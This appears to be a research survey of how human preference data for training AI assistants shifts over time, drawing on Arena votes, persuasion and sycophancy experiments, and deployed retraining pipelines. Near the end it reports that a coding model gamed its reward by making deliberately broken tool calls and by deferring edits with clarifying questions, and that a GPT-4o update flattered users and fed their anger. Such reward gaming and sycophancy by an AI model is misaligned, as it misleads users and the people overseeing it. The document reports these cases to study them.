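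For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. The ranking of the models hardly changed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13, so any drift was probably slower than 0.25 points a month. That would justify a window of more than four months for a company with 1,000 comparisons a month.

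A reward model that learns only which answer won would be largely unaffected by the stricter standard. A company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have a bigger problem, because the same rating would mean something different a year later. The flat ranking is also weak evidence about whether particular tastes changed, because a growing preference for short answers could help the stronger model in some pairs and hurt it in others, leaving the average unchanged.

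Chen and colleagues also followed 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month, and found a rise of 1.90 points a month within each identifier. The identifiers come from network addresses, so one may cover a whole office. The rise persisted when they controlled for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, and during periods when the website's interface didn't change. But the voting log contains no prompt text, and part of the rise could be due to questions becoming harder in ways the difficulty tags miss.

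Chen and colleagues' explanation is that as people get used to better models, they expect more from every model, including those that haven't changed. The overall figures fit this explanation. A typical model from August 2024 has an expected score of about 78% against one from May 2023, but the site-wide share of "both are bad" votes was almost the same in the two months, at 19.4% and 20.6%. The change was also common to most models. When Chen and colleagues used other pairs to estimate how harshly people voted each month and subtracted this, the average trend for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

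*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence over two years. It brought back 530 of the 1,500 people who had rated AI answers for PRISM and asked them to compare new models blind. They preferred models fine-tuned on the old PRISM ratings to the same model without that training, so two-year-old preferences were still useful. The lasting preferences may partly be a general liking for long and flattering answers, since the fine-tuning increased both length and flattery. The experiment doesn't show how much preferences had changed, because participants wrote new prompts and judged new answers. It also didn't include a model trained on fresh ratings, which might have done even better.

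*HorizonBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring change directly in one respect, because participants rated the same 52 items in seven surveys, two weeks apart. They also described planned events and other changes in their lives, which may help researchers connect a new preference to an outside cause. A company could use the same design with pairs of AI answers.

### How a change of raters looks like drift

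As with the younger and older raters described earlier, an average can rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that in both waves of data collection, one group of raters chooses a certain answer style 40% of the time and another chooses it 70% of the time. The first wave has equal numbers from each group, so the average is 55%. In the second wave, 30% of raters come from the first group and 70% from the second, so the average is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 70 = 61%.

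Any change in the average has two parts:

change = Σ (group's old share × change in its preference) + Σ (change in group's share × its new preference).

In this example, the first sum is zero and the second is −0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 6. The two parts can also cancel out. If both groups had come to like the style less, at 34% and 64%, the second wave would have averaged 55%, the same as the first, and the company would have missed the change.

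*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) had a group of highly educated, specially trained annotators and an external group judge the same 209 pairs of answers. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and chose opposite winners on 4.5%. On the rest, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie. Replacing one group with the other would change about 30% of the labels, mostly because the groups disagreed about when two answers were equally good.

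If the company knows which group each rater belongs to, it can reweight the second wave to match the first. Each judgment from the first group gets a weight of 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and each from the second gets 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. The weighted average is 55%, and the apparent drift disappears. Reweighting reduces precision somewhat, since 1,000 comparisons weighted this way carry about as much information as 840 with equal weights.

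Reweighting doesn't work if the company hasn't recorded the trait that affects ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that people rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. If the share of more consistent annotators in a vendor's pool fell from 50% to 30%, the average rating would fall by about 2.6 points. Demographic quotas would not prevent this, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency.

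A company that doesn't know the groups can use an overlapping panel, bringing back some raters from the first wave and comparing them with the newcomers. Suppose returning raters make up half of the second wave and still include equal numbers from both groups. They choose the style 55% of the time, as before, so the newcomers must choose it 67% of the time to produce the overall 61%. The company can then see that the rise came from its recruitment, because a drift in preferences would have changed the returning raters' choices too.

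However, the returning raters may differ from those who left. Only about a third of the original PRISM participants took part in PRISM-X. A company can reduce this problem by comparing returning raters' new answers with their earlier ones, and by checking whether those earlier answers differed from the answers of people who didn't come back.

### Changes in the question, the instructions and the work

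Labels can also change when the raters and their preferences stay the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants the scoring rules of a simple driving game, then asked them to choose between pairs of paths. The rules gave everyone the same underlying reward, but people could apply them in different ways. They could add up the points a path earns, called partial return, or measure how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones, called regret. For example, judged by partial return, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but judged by regret, buying the ticket was a mistake either way.

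In groups of about 40 people, displaying one of these measures next to each path made participants' choices follow it more closely. Training people to calculate a measure had a similar effect in groups of ten. Changing only the question had smaller effects, in groups of nine. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards partial return. A question about better decision-making was meant to move choices towards regret, but the shift was not significant. In a version of the game with random events, another question significantly moved people towards a measure it was not designed to promote.

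These participants compared paths on a grid, and the distinction between the measures largely disappears when people compare single chatbot replies, so the exact effects may not carry over to preference data for assistants. But the experiments show that a company can change its labels by changing its instructions, even if nobody's underlying reward changes.

Companies revise instructions while collecting data. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting six weeks, with the first weeks reserved for calibration, so a difference between the first and last batches may reflect the change in procedure. The interface may also matter. For example, users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly. Lambert notes that the interface's effects are not well studied.

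Labeling work changes raters too. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled techniques of social influence in texts before and after a longer labeling task. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They also worked faster the second time. Some of the disagreement may reflect learning, since experienced annotators should correct earlier mistakes.

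Rater fatigue can look like a change in preferences. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports on three annotators who labeled 3,565 Setswana tweets in eight batches. Agreement among them fell by more than 32 points on a 100-point scale, and two showed patterns that suggested they were labeling without much thought. Researchers using an overlapping panel can mistake such changes for preference drift, because the returning raters have done the most labeling. If the returning raters' judgments have changed but those of otherwise similar newcomers match the first wave, the labeling work is the more likely cause.

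### Whether new raters are unexposed to AI

New raters haven't been worn down by earlier batches, but most of them will have used AI before. Kirk and colleagues write that hundreds of millions of people use AI services that personalize their answers. When a company asks its own users to choose between two replies, every rater has used its product. Paid raters may have used AI too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* recruited people on Prolific who could supply recent questions from their own ChatGPT accounts, and kept the judgments of 87 of them. This doesn't show what share of Prolific workers use ChatGPT, because people without an account couldn't take part.

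The Arena votes suggest that replacing raters with new ones doesn't restore the earlier standard. Chen and colleagues found that voters who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. On the same pair of answers, the chance of a "both are bad" verdict rose by 1.25 percentage points for each month later a voter arrived, or 15 points over a year at that rate. Experience with better AI elsewhere is a plausible reason, but the log doesn't record what else the voters had used.

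A company therefore has to ask its raters how they use AI, and its own assistant in particular. A rater who has used only a rival's assistant may be unexposed to the company's, unless the two have similar habits. Without these answers, the company can't tell whether it has enough unexposed raters to keep substantive responses rated above flattering ones, as in the earlier example. PRISM asked participants how they used language models, and Kirk and colleagues linked those answers to a second set two years later. Researchers could use the linked data to check whether people whose use grew also changed their stated preferences more, but they would still need an experiment to show that AI caused the difference.

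Raters may also use AI to do the labeling, in which case some of the supposedly human data are an AI model's opinions. A common quality check, agreement with experts, can miss this. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, GPT-4 agreed with the expert group on 64% of the pairs, and the external group agreed with the experts on 70%, but GPT-4 and the external group agreed with each other on only 44%. If the external raters had passed a random fifth of their pairs to GPT-4, their agreement with the experts would have fallen only to about 69%, far too small a change to detect with 209 pairs. If raters used the company's own assistant in this way, its judgments would go into the data for its successor, even if no one's preferences had changed.

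## Experiments on whether AI systems change what people prefer

Heavy AI users may have different preferences from other people simply because people who like long, warm answers use chatbots more. Randomized experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to AI systems by chance. Some measure factual beliefs, others measure opinions and decisions, and a few measure how people rate AI answers. Only ratings of answers enter preference data directly. Changed beliefs and opinions enter when a prompt touches on the subject. For example, raters who have come to support a policy might start to favor answers that defend it.

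### Beliefs, opinions and decisions

Qiu and colleagues cite early findings that writing with a language model's help can influence people's opinions (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023) and that biases can grow as people and AI systems interact (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). They caution that much of the early evidence on these feedback loops between people and AI came from artificial laboratory tasks, such as sorting images into two categories.

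Later experiments use ordinary conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four such experiments with 6,923 people. In the three on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Either an AI system or a person tried to persuade them, except in a control group, which talked to ChatGPT about something non-political. In the first two experiments, AI raised agreement by 13.9 points more than the control conversation did, compared with 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters and 4.7 for randomly chosen online workers.

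AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell the two apart, so some participants probably acquired false beliefs as well as new opinions.

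That AI was instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested something closer to everyday advice. Each of 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to another participant. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after chatting with an AI system, or after chatting with a version told to be more sycophantic (flattering and agreeable).

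The standard version was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that didn't. But compared with no chat, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the opposite. The more sycophantic version left people about as far apart as no chat did. In tasks with a correct answer, the standard version also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, which suggests that the information it gave helped more than its flattery hurt.

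These results are reassuring about polarization, but less so about preference data. The advice still moved people's choices closer together, about as much in matters of taste as in matters of fact. If AI use made raters more alike in the same way, they would agree more in the next batch of comparisons, and a developer could easily mistake this for better labeling.

Other experiments found little change. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues (2025) detected no effect of standard models on attitudes towards four polarized political issues, although models deliberately made sycophantic or the reverse sometimes shifted them. In an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026), attitudes towards self-driving cars stayed largely the same after people discussed the cars with an AI. So an assistant not set up to persuade probably changes opinions much less than Hackenburg and colleagues' figures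 suggest.

### Preferences for AI over people

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied whether people want to discuss their feelings with an AI system or a person. The 944 people in the final sample each chose a partner, and the researchers then assigned one at random regardless of that choice. After a five-minute chat, 70.1% of those who had talked to AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger.

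Five minutes with AI seems to have increased people's preference for it only slightly. About 68% of the people assigned to AI had asked for AI in the first place, and the share choosing it rose by only two or three points afterward. In the group assigned to a human, the share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap between the groups therefore came from people who talked to a stranger and found that they would do so again, perhaps because the stranger was much less judgmental than they had expected.

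Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. The table shows the share who said they would choose AI for talking about personal issues.

| Assigned topic | Before | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
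| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Daily use alone did not change this preference, since it hardly changed among people who discussed non-personal matters. The groups started at different levels, which weakens the comparison. A gap of 11 points would rarely arise by chance if the groups were of similar size. Fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final sample, so the people who stayed may have differed between groups. The statistical analysis adjusts for each person's starting preference, but cannot adjust for every such difference.

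Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found a smaller shift in a three-week trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none, and the AI users had up to 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between people's willingness to ask AI for advice and their willingness to ask friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The trial found no detectable effect on intellectual humility or on how well participants felt other people understood them.

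Preferences of this kind can affect the data by changing what people use the assistant for, even though they do not appear in comparisons between two AI answers. If personal conversations lead to more personal conversations, the company will collect more comparisons about comforting replies and fewer about topics such as spreadsheets.

### Preferences among AI answers

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how exposure to a style of answer changes its appeal. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and acted like a friend, while the coldest was formal and distant. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks,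 and rated it from 0 to 100 after each conversation.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings were about the same for both styles throughout the month.

In the earlier flattery example, exposure increased people's taste for what they were shown, but here exposure to warmth made it less appealing, which corresponds to a negative feedback strength, b. If b is −0.3, Hardt's rule gives a limit of s/1.3, so repeated retraining would settle at about 77% of the stable signal instead of amplifying it. But people who used the cold versions came to like what they were given, which looks like positive feedback. The effect may therefore depend on which style people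 start with, in which case a single value of b would describe it badly.

Each participant rated only their own version, so falling scores could mean that participants had tired of warm answers in general or only of this model's jokes. To find out, researchers could assign people to a style for several weeks and then ask everyone to compare the same pairs of unfamiliar answers. These comparisons would show directly how much of the old model's style reappears in the preference data for the next one.

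In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants exchange three rounds of messages with each of the three AI versions, unlabeled and in random order, then pick the one they most wanted to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. They were not detectably more likely to pick the version they had met first, but a test with 500 people could easily miss an effect of less than about four percentage points. Three rounds of messages are also too few to form a habit.

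The evidence on flattery is mixed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that users clearly prefer AI that validates them unconditionally. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already provide about as much validation as users want. Kirk and colleagues' warmth experiment fits this explanation, because moderately warm versions were more appealing than either extreme. If a developer keeps retraining on such preferences, warmth or flattery might level off once it reaches the amount people want.

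All three results show how much people like flattery or warmth, but not how much exposure adds to that liking. In Hardt's terms, the choices of people who have just met a style mostly reveal s, and estimating b requires people with different histories of exposure. An assistant can become sycophantic because people have always enjoyed praise, even if AI hasn't changed their preferences. In that case, new data would record their taste correctly.

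Recorded preferences may also be easy to move because people hold some of them loosely. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped annotators' stated preferences and the annotators did not notice, which psychologists call choice blindness. The researchers also found that reward models absorbed the resulting errors with no visible change in standard measures of their quality. If an assistant had nudged raters towards its own style, the company behind it would probably see nothing wrong in those measures either.

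### How long the influence lasts

A conversation's influence does little harm to the data if it fades before the company next asks for ratings, but if it lasts for weeks, the company records it as a new preference. Experiments that measure people only once, right after the conversation, cannot show whether the influence lasts.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. In the political experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals 5–10 months after the conversation (median 10). Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

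A fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to a persuasive AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group. About four and a half months later, neither AI nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

A company that collects data every month needs to know how much of the effect remains after one month, but two measurements nearly a year apart are consistent with a wide range of answers. If AI's political effect shrank at a constant rate over ten months, it halved every 3.6 months and was still about 10.7 points after one month. If most of it instead vanished within days and the rest was permanent, only 1.9 points remained after one month. A monthly batch would contain most of the influence in the first case and very little in the second, while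 a batch collected a year later would contain little in either case. Short cycles are therefore better for tracking outside drift but also more likely to record a temporary influence.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a single conversation had an effect a month later, using a separate group of 1,506 people. Those who had talked to a warm version of the AI were no more interested in future AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. In the main trial, however, four weeks of warm conversations raised this interest by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale compared with cold ones. Four weeks of warm conversations also increased belief that AI is actually conscious by 4.9 points, while a single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief a month later.

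These results don't establish that influence lasts only when people use the AI repeatedly, because the two trials also differed in timing. People in the main trial answered at the end of four weeks of almost daily use, while people in the other trial had gone a month without talking to the model. Kirk and colleagues also did not assign people to the two trials at random. A follow-up a month after the last daily conversation would show whether repetition makes the effect last.

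How fast a single conversation's influence fades matters less for an assistant people use daily, because the next conversation renews it. Suppose each day's conversation moves a preference by 1 point, and half of any movement disappears within a week. If the effects add up, a daily user ends up about 10.6 points from where they started and stays there. The company would record nearly all of that shift whether it collected data weekly or yearly, because its users never stop using the assistant for long enough for the shift to fade.

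Real effects may not add up like this. The appeal of warmth fell with repetition, and people who have moved a long way towards an opinion have less room to move further. The effects of repeated use are also hard to measure. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared personalized and non-personalized AI over several sessions of relationship advice, and found that many of the changes in participants' perceptions and attitudes occurred whether or not the model was personalized. The study suggests that repeated contact with AI may have caused these changes, but repeatedly answering the same survey could also have caused them. Separating these explanations would require a group that answered the surveys without using AI.

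### When new raters escape the influence

Replacing raters removes habits they formed while labeling, but not the influence of a widely used assistant, because that influence is not confined to the raters who leave.

Suppose using an assistant has increased its users' preference for short answers by 10 points, and every current rater uses it. If 60% of the replacements also use it, their average preference will be 6 points higher than it would have been without AI, so hiring them removes only 4 of the 10 points. To remove all 10, the company would have to recruit only people who neither use the assistant nor have been indirectly influenced by it.

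AI may also change the preferences of people who never use chatbots. They still read emails, articles and homework that others wrote with one, and may come to expect the same style. If this raised non-users' preference by 3 points, the mixed group of new raters would be 7.2 points above the original level, and a group of non-users would be 3 points above it. Experiments that assign individuals to use AI or not cannot easily detect such an effect, because the control group lives in the same society and any change AI has made to both groups cancels out of the comparison.

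Some influence happens during the rating task. A rater who talks to an assistant for 15 minutes and then judges the conversation has already been exposed to its arguments and flattery. Hackenburg and colleagues found their largest effects at this point. To change the rating, this influence only has to last until the rater submits it, and it affects raters on their first day as well as those in their second year.

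People can also answer differently when they know an AI system will learn from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe experiments by Treiman and colleagues (2024 and 2025) in which people often adjusted their judgments when they believed an AI system would learn from them, and sometimes overrode their own views to teach it the norms they wanted. New raters who know their answers will train an AI system can do the same.

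Unexposed raters don't always give the more useful answer, either. Because the appeal of warmth faded, Kirk and colleagues conclude that the brief, one-off judgments typical of AI training overestimate how much people will like warm behavior in the long run. A company that hired only new raters would keep overestimating it. A developer designing for daily users would learn more from the experienced raters in this case, even though the AI had changed their preferences.

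## Deployed systems: short cycles in practice and traces of feedback

Companies already collect preference data repeatedly, and some retrain a model several times a day. The new models usually do better than the ones they replace. But developers adopted short cycles mainly to correct for policy shift, in which the assistant starts writing different answers and the reward model becomes unreliable. These improvements are therefore weak evidence that recollection keeps up with people's changing preferences.

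### Weekly batches from paid raters

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assistant that Anthropic updated about once a week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with the latest versions and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. Anthropic added the resulting 22,000 comparisons to 96,000 earlier ones when training new reward models and assistants.

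Anthropic collected new comparisons to make the reward model's scores more reliable for very good answers. Reinforcement learning pushes an assistant towards answers with high predicted ratings, but the early data contained few answers that good, so the reward model's scores were least reliable for them. Each new assistant wrote more answers of this quality, and comparisons between them supplied the missing data. Anthropic would have needed these comparisons even if raters' preferences had not changed.

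Bai and colleagues checked that the improvement didn't come simply from having more data. They trained one assistant on 44,000 comparisons from the first stage of the project, and another on about the same number drawn equally from the first stage, a middle stage and the weekly updates. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. The two datasets differed in the quality of the answers, in their dates and probably in their raters, so the experiment can't show that changing preferences mattered. The weekly stage also lasted only five weeks. Preferences would have moved by little more than 1 percentage point in that time, even at 1 point a month, the faster rate in the earlier calculations.

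The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of the raters' choices in the first stage, 70% in the middle stage and 67% in the weekly updates. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to better answers in the later stages, which made the raters' choices harder to predict. A company that saw only these figures might suspect drift instead.

The pool of raters also changed during Bai and colleagues' project, and they expect that its quality improved. They also found that the gaps between some models' scores had narrowed since an earlier experiment. The main difference was in how the models generated text, but they suggest that raters may also have come to expect more after working mostly with better assistants. This would resemble the rising standards of Chatbot Arena voters, but the experiment wasn't designed to test whether raters' expectations had risen.

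Meta used a similar schedule for the assistant described in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators delivered about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and the company trained five successive versions of the assistant. Meta also gave policy shift as its reason. The reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new version's answers, so annotators judged answers from the latest versions before each new round of training.

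Meta kept using its older data. It also kept the public datasets it had originally used only to get started, because they did no visible harm and might stop the assistant from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. In another part of the training, Meta trained the third version of the assistant on the best answers from the second version alone, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta reports that including the best answers from all earlier versions solved the problem, but gives no figures.

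*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, with new comparisons in each. Meta trained the reward model on every comparison available at the time, but used only the latest batches to train the assistant through Direct Preference Optimization. This makes sense if policy shift is the main concern. A reward model can learn something from any pair of answers, but the assistant probably learns most from answers like those it would write now. Meta also made the prompts more complex as the model improved, so successive batches would have differed even if the annotators and their preferences had stayed the same.

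Keeping all the old data would be risky if preferences changed quickly, because old and new comparisons would conflict. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, where the rater never changed, training on data from every round worked best. The developers kept the old comparisons, which suggests they saw no serious conflict, but they could have checked this more directly by asking raters to judge some old answers again.

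### A reward model that was out of date within a month

Meta has since published more detailed figures in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company released eight of them between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. For each version, it sampled recent conversations, collected annotators' judgments of the answers, retrained its reward models and then trained a new chat model.

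Meta aimed to increase engagement, which it measured by breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much they used them if they did so at all). In week-long A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version, seven of the eight new versions increased both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Both groups used the product in the same week, so outside drift would have affected them equally. The tests therefore show that a new version suited that week's users better than the old one, but not whether their preferences had changed.

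Nie and colleagues also tested how quickly a reward model becomes outdated. The table shows what percentage of annotators' choices each reward model predicted correctly when annotators judged the last reply in an existing conversation. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September 23 batch | October 18 batch | November 18 batch | December 29 batch |
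|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23, 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October 18, 2024 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November 18, 2024 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December 29, 2024 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model's accuracy fell by 15 points on a batch dated only 25 days later. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves instead of reading existing conversations, the September model predicted 50–51% of their choices in the three later batches, hardly better than guessing.

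These figures strongly support frequent recollection, but slow preference drift does not explain them well. Under steady drift, the September model should have done worse on each later batch, but it did about as well on the December batch as on the October one. The December model, trained on all four batches, also predicted the September choices slightly better than the September model did. If annotators had come to reject the kinds of answers they once preferred, the old and new labels would have conflicted, and the December model should have predicted the old ones less accurately.

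Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch contained fairly distinct preference patterns, and attribute the lack of conflict to annotation guidelines that they changed as little as possible. The material kept changing, because each version wrote differently and the company added features such as image generation after the launch. But the table doesn't rule out changed preferences, because a reward model may identify which version wrote an answer from its style and learn a separate rule for each version. It could then fit contradictory judgments from September and December without a visible loss of accuracy.

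Noisy labels can make it hard to see whether new data have helped. In another experiment, three annotators judged each pair of answers. A reward model trained on the pairs where all three agreed scored 59.0% on a test with one randomly chosen label per pair, the same as a model without this training. On test pairs where all three agreed, the training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9%. A company that checks its reward model against single labels could therefore wrongly conclude that new data had not helped.

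Nie and colleagues also measured the benefit of recent prompts. They started two training runs from the same model, one with prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other with prompts from conversations with earlier ones. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Nie and colleagues attribute this to recent prompts being closer to what the next version will encounter, since each prompt includes the conversation so far, part of which the deployed model wrote. Users' interests may also have changed.

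Training on such conversations can pass a model's habits to its successor without changing anybody's preferences. When Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, the average number of emojis in the chat model's replies still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations. Someone who saw emoji use rise from one version to the next could easily mistake the increase for a growing preference for emojis among users.

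Monthly releases did not prevent overoptimization either. On users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, but in only 43.7% on internal conversations. With real users, version 12 then increased breadth by just 0.05% and reduced depth by 2.9%. To guard against overoptimization, Meta now aims for the reward model to score a new version's answers higher less than 65% of the time.

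### Retraining within hours on users' reactions

The company behind the code editor Cursor retrains much more often, and learns from its users' reactions instead of paid ratings. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

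0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

The company takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. It works this fast because it trains with a policy gradient algorithm, which uses the rewards for a model's own suggestions to estimate how to adjust that model. After the adjustment, the existing data come from a slightly different model, so the company has to release the new one to get suitable data.

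The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities, programmers accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

Cursor later used a similar approach for Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it for serious faults. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up message. Jackson and colleagues give the same reason as Jain for the short cycle, and add that training on an older model's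 data increases the risk of overoptimization.

Preference drift is very unlikely to require cycles this short. Even at 1 point a month, preferences would move by less than 0.01 point in five hours. The reported gains don't show whether using these tools changes what programmers want. Someone might accept more of Tab's suggestions because they have gotten used to its style, and the next version would learn from this as if the suggestions had improved.

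The cycle may have to lengthen as coding models take on longer tasks. Composer currently receives users' feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future users to return every few hours or less often. They expect this feedback to be clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

Data that are only hours old can still reward the wrong behavior. Composer uses tools, for instance to read files, and the company originally discarded examples in which it called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply.

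Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work on real users than in a simulated test, and that each trick serves as a bug report. As they state, this depends on the reward capturing what users want. In both examples, the engineers had to correct how they calculated the reward. New data alone would not have helped, because the faulty rule would have rewarded the same trick in every batch.

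Meta had access to similar reactions from users of its AI characters, but decided against using them directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues found that people often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question, so training on these reactions would teach a model to write long answers instead of asking questions. People also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

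This timing can make flattery look popular even if users don't care about it. In an invented example, one reply in ten is the last in its conversation. Users give a thumbs-up to 10% of last replies and 2% of other replies, whatever they contain. Flattery appears in 60% of last replies and 10% of others. Flattering replies therefore get a thumbs-up 5.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for other replies. A reward model that ignores a reply's position would learn that flattery more than doubles the chance of a thumbs-up, and a larger or newer batch would reinforce this error.

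### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

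OpenAI had made five major updates to this model in about a year, training each with a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably added to the problem because they sometimes favor agreeable answers.

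Recent feedback did not prevent the fault because it shared the bias. Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which can measure ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

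In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI writes that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Shorter retraining cycles don't help with this problem, because they put ratings to use sooner but don't change how hastily users give them. A rating given within seconds, however recent, can't show whether the user will still be glad of the advice a month later. In the companionship trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, warm versions of an AI became less appealing over four weeks.

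The case shows the effect of a flawed signal, but it doesn't prove that AI had changed users' preferences. OpenAI didn't report how much users liked agreement before and after they used its models. The faulty version was also in use for only a few days, so it had little time to change the people whose ratings would train the next one. Earlier versions of ChatGPT may have increased users' taste for agreement, but people who had always liked agreement would have given the same ratings.

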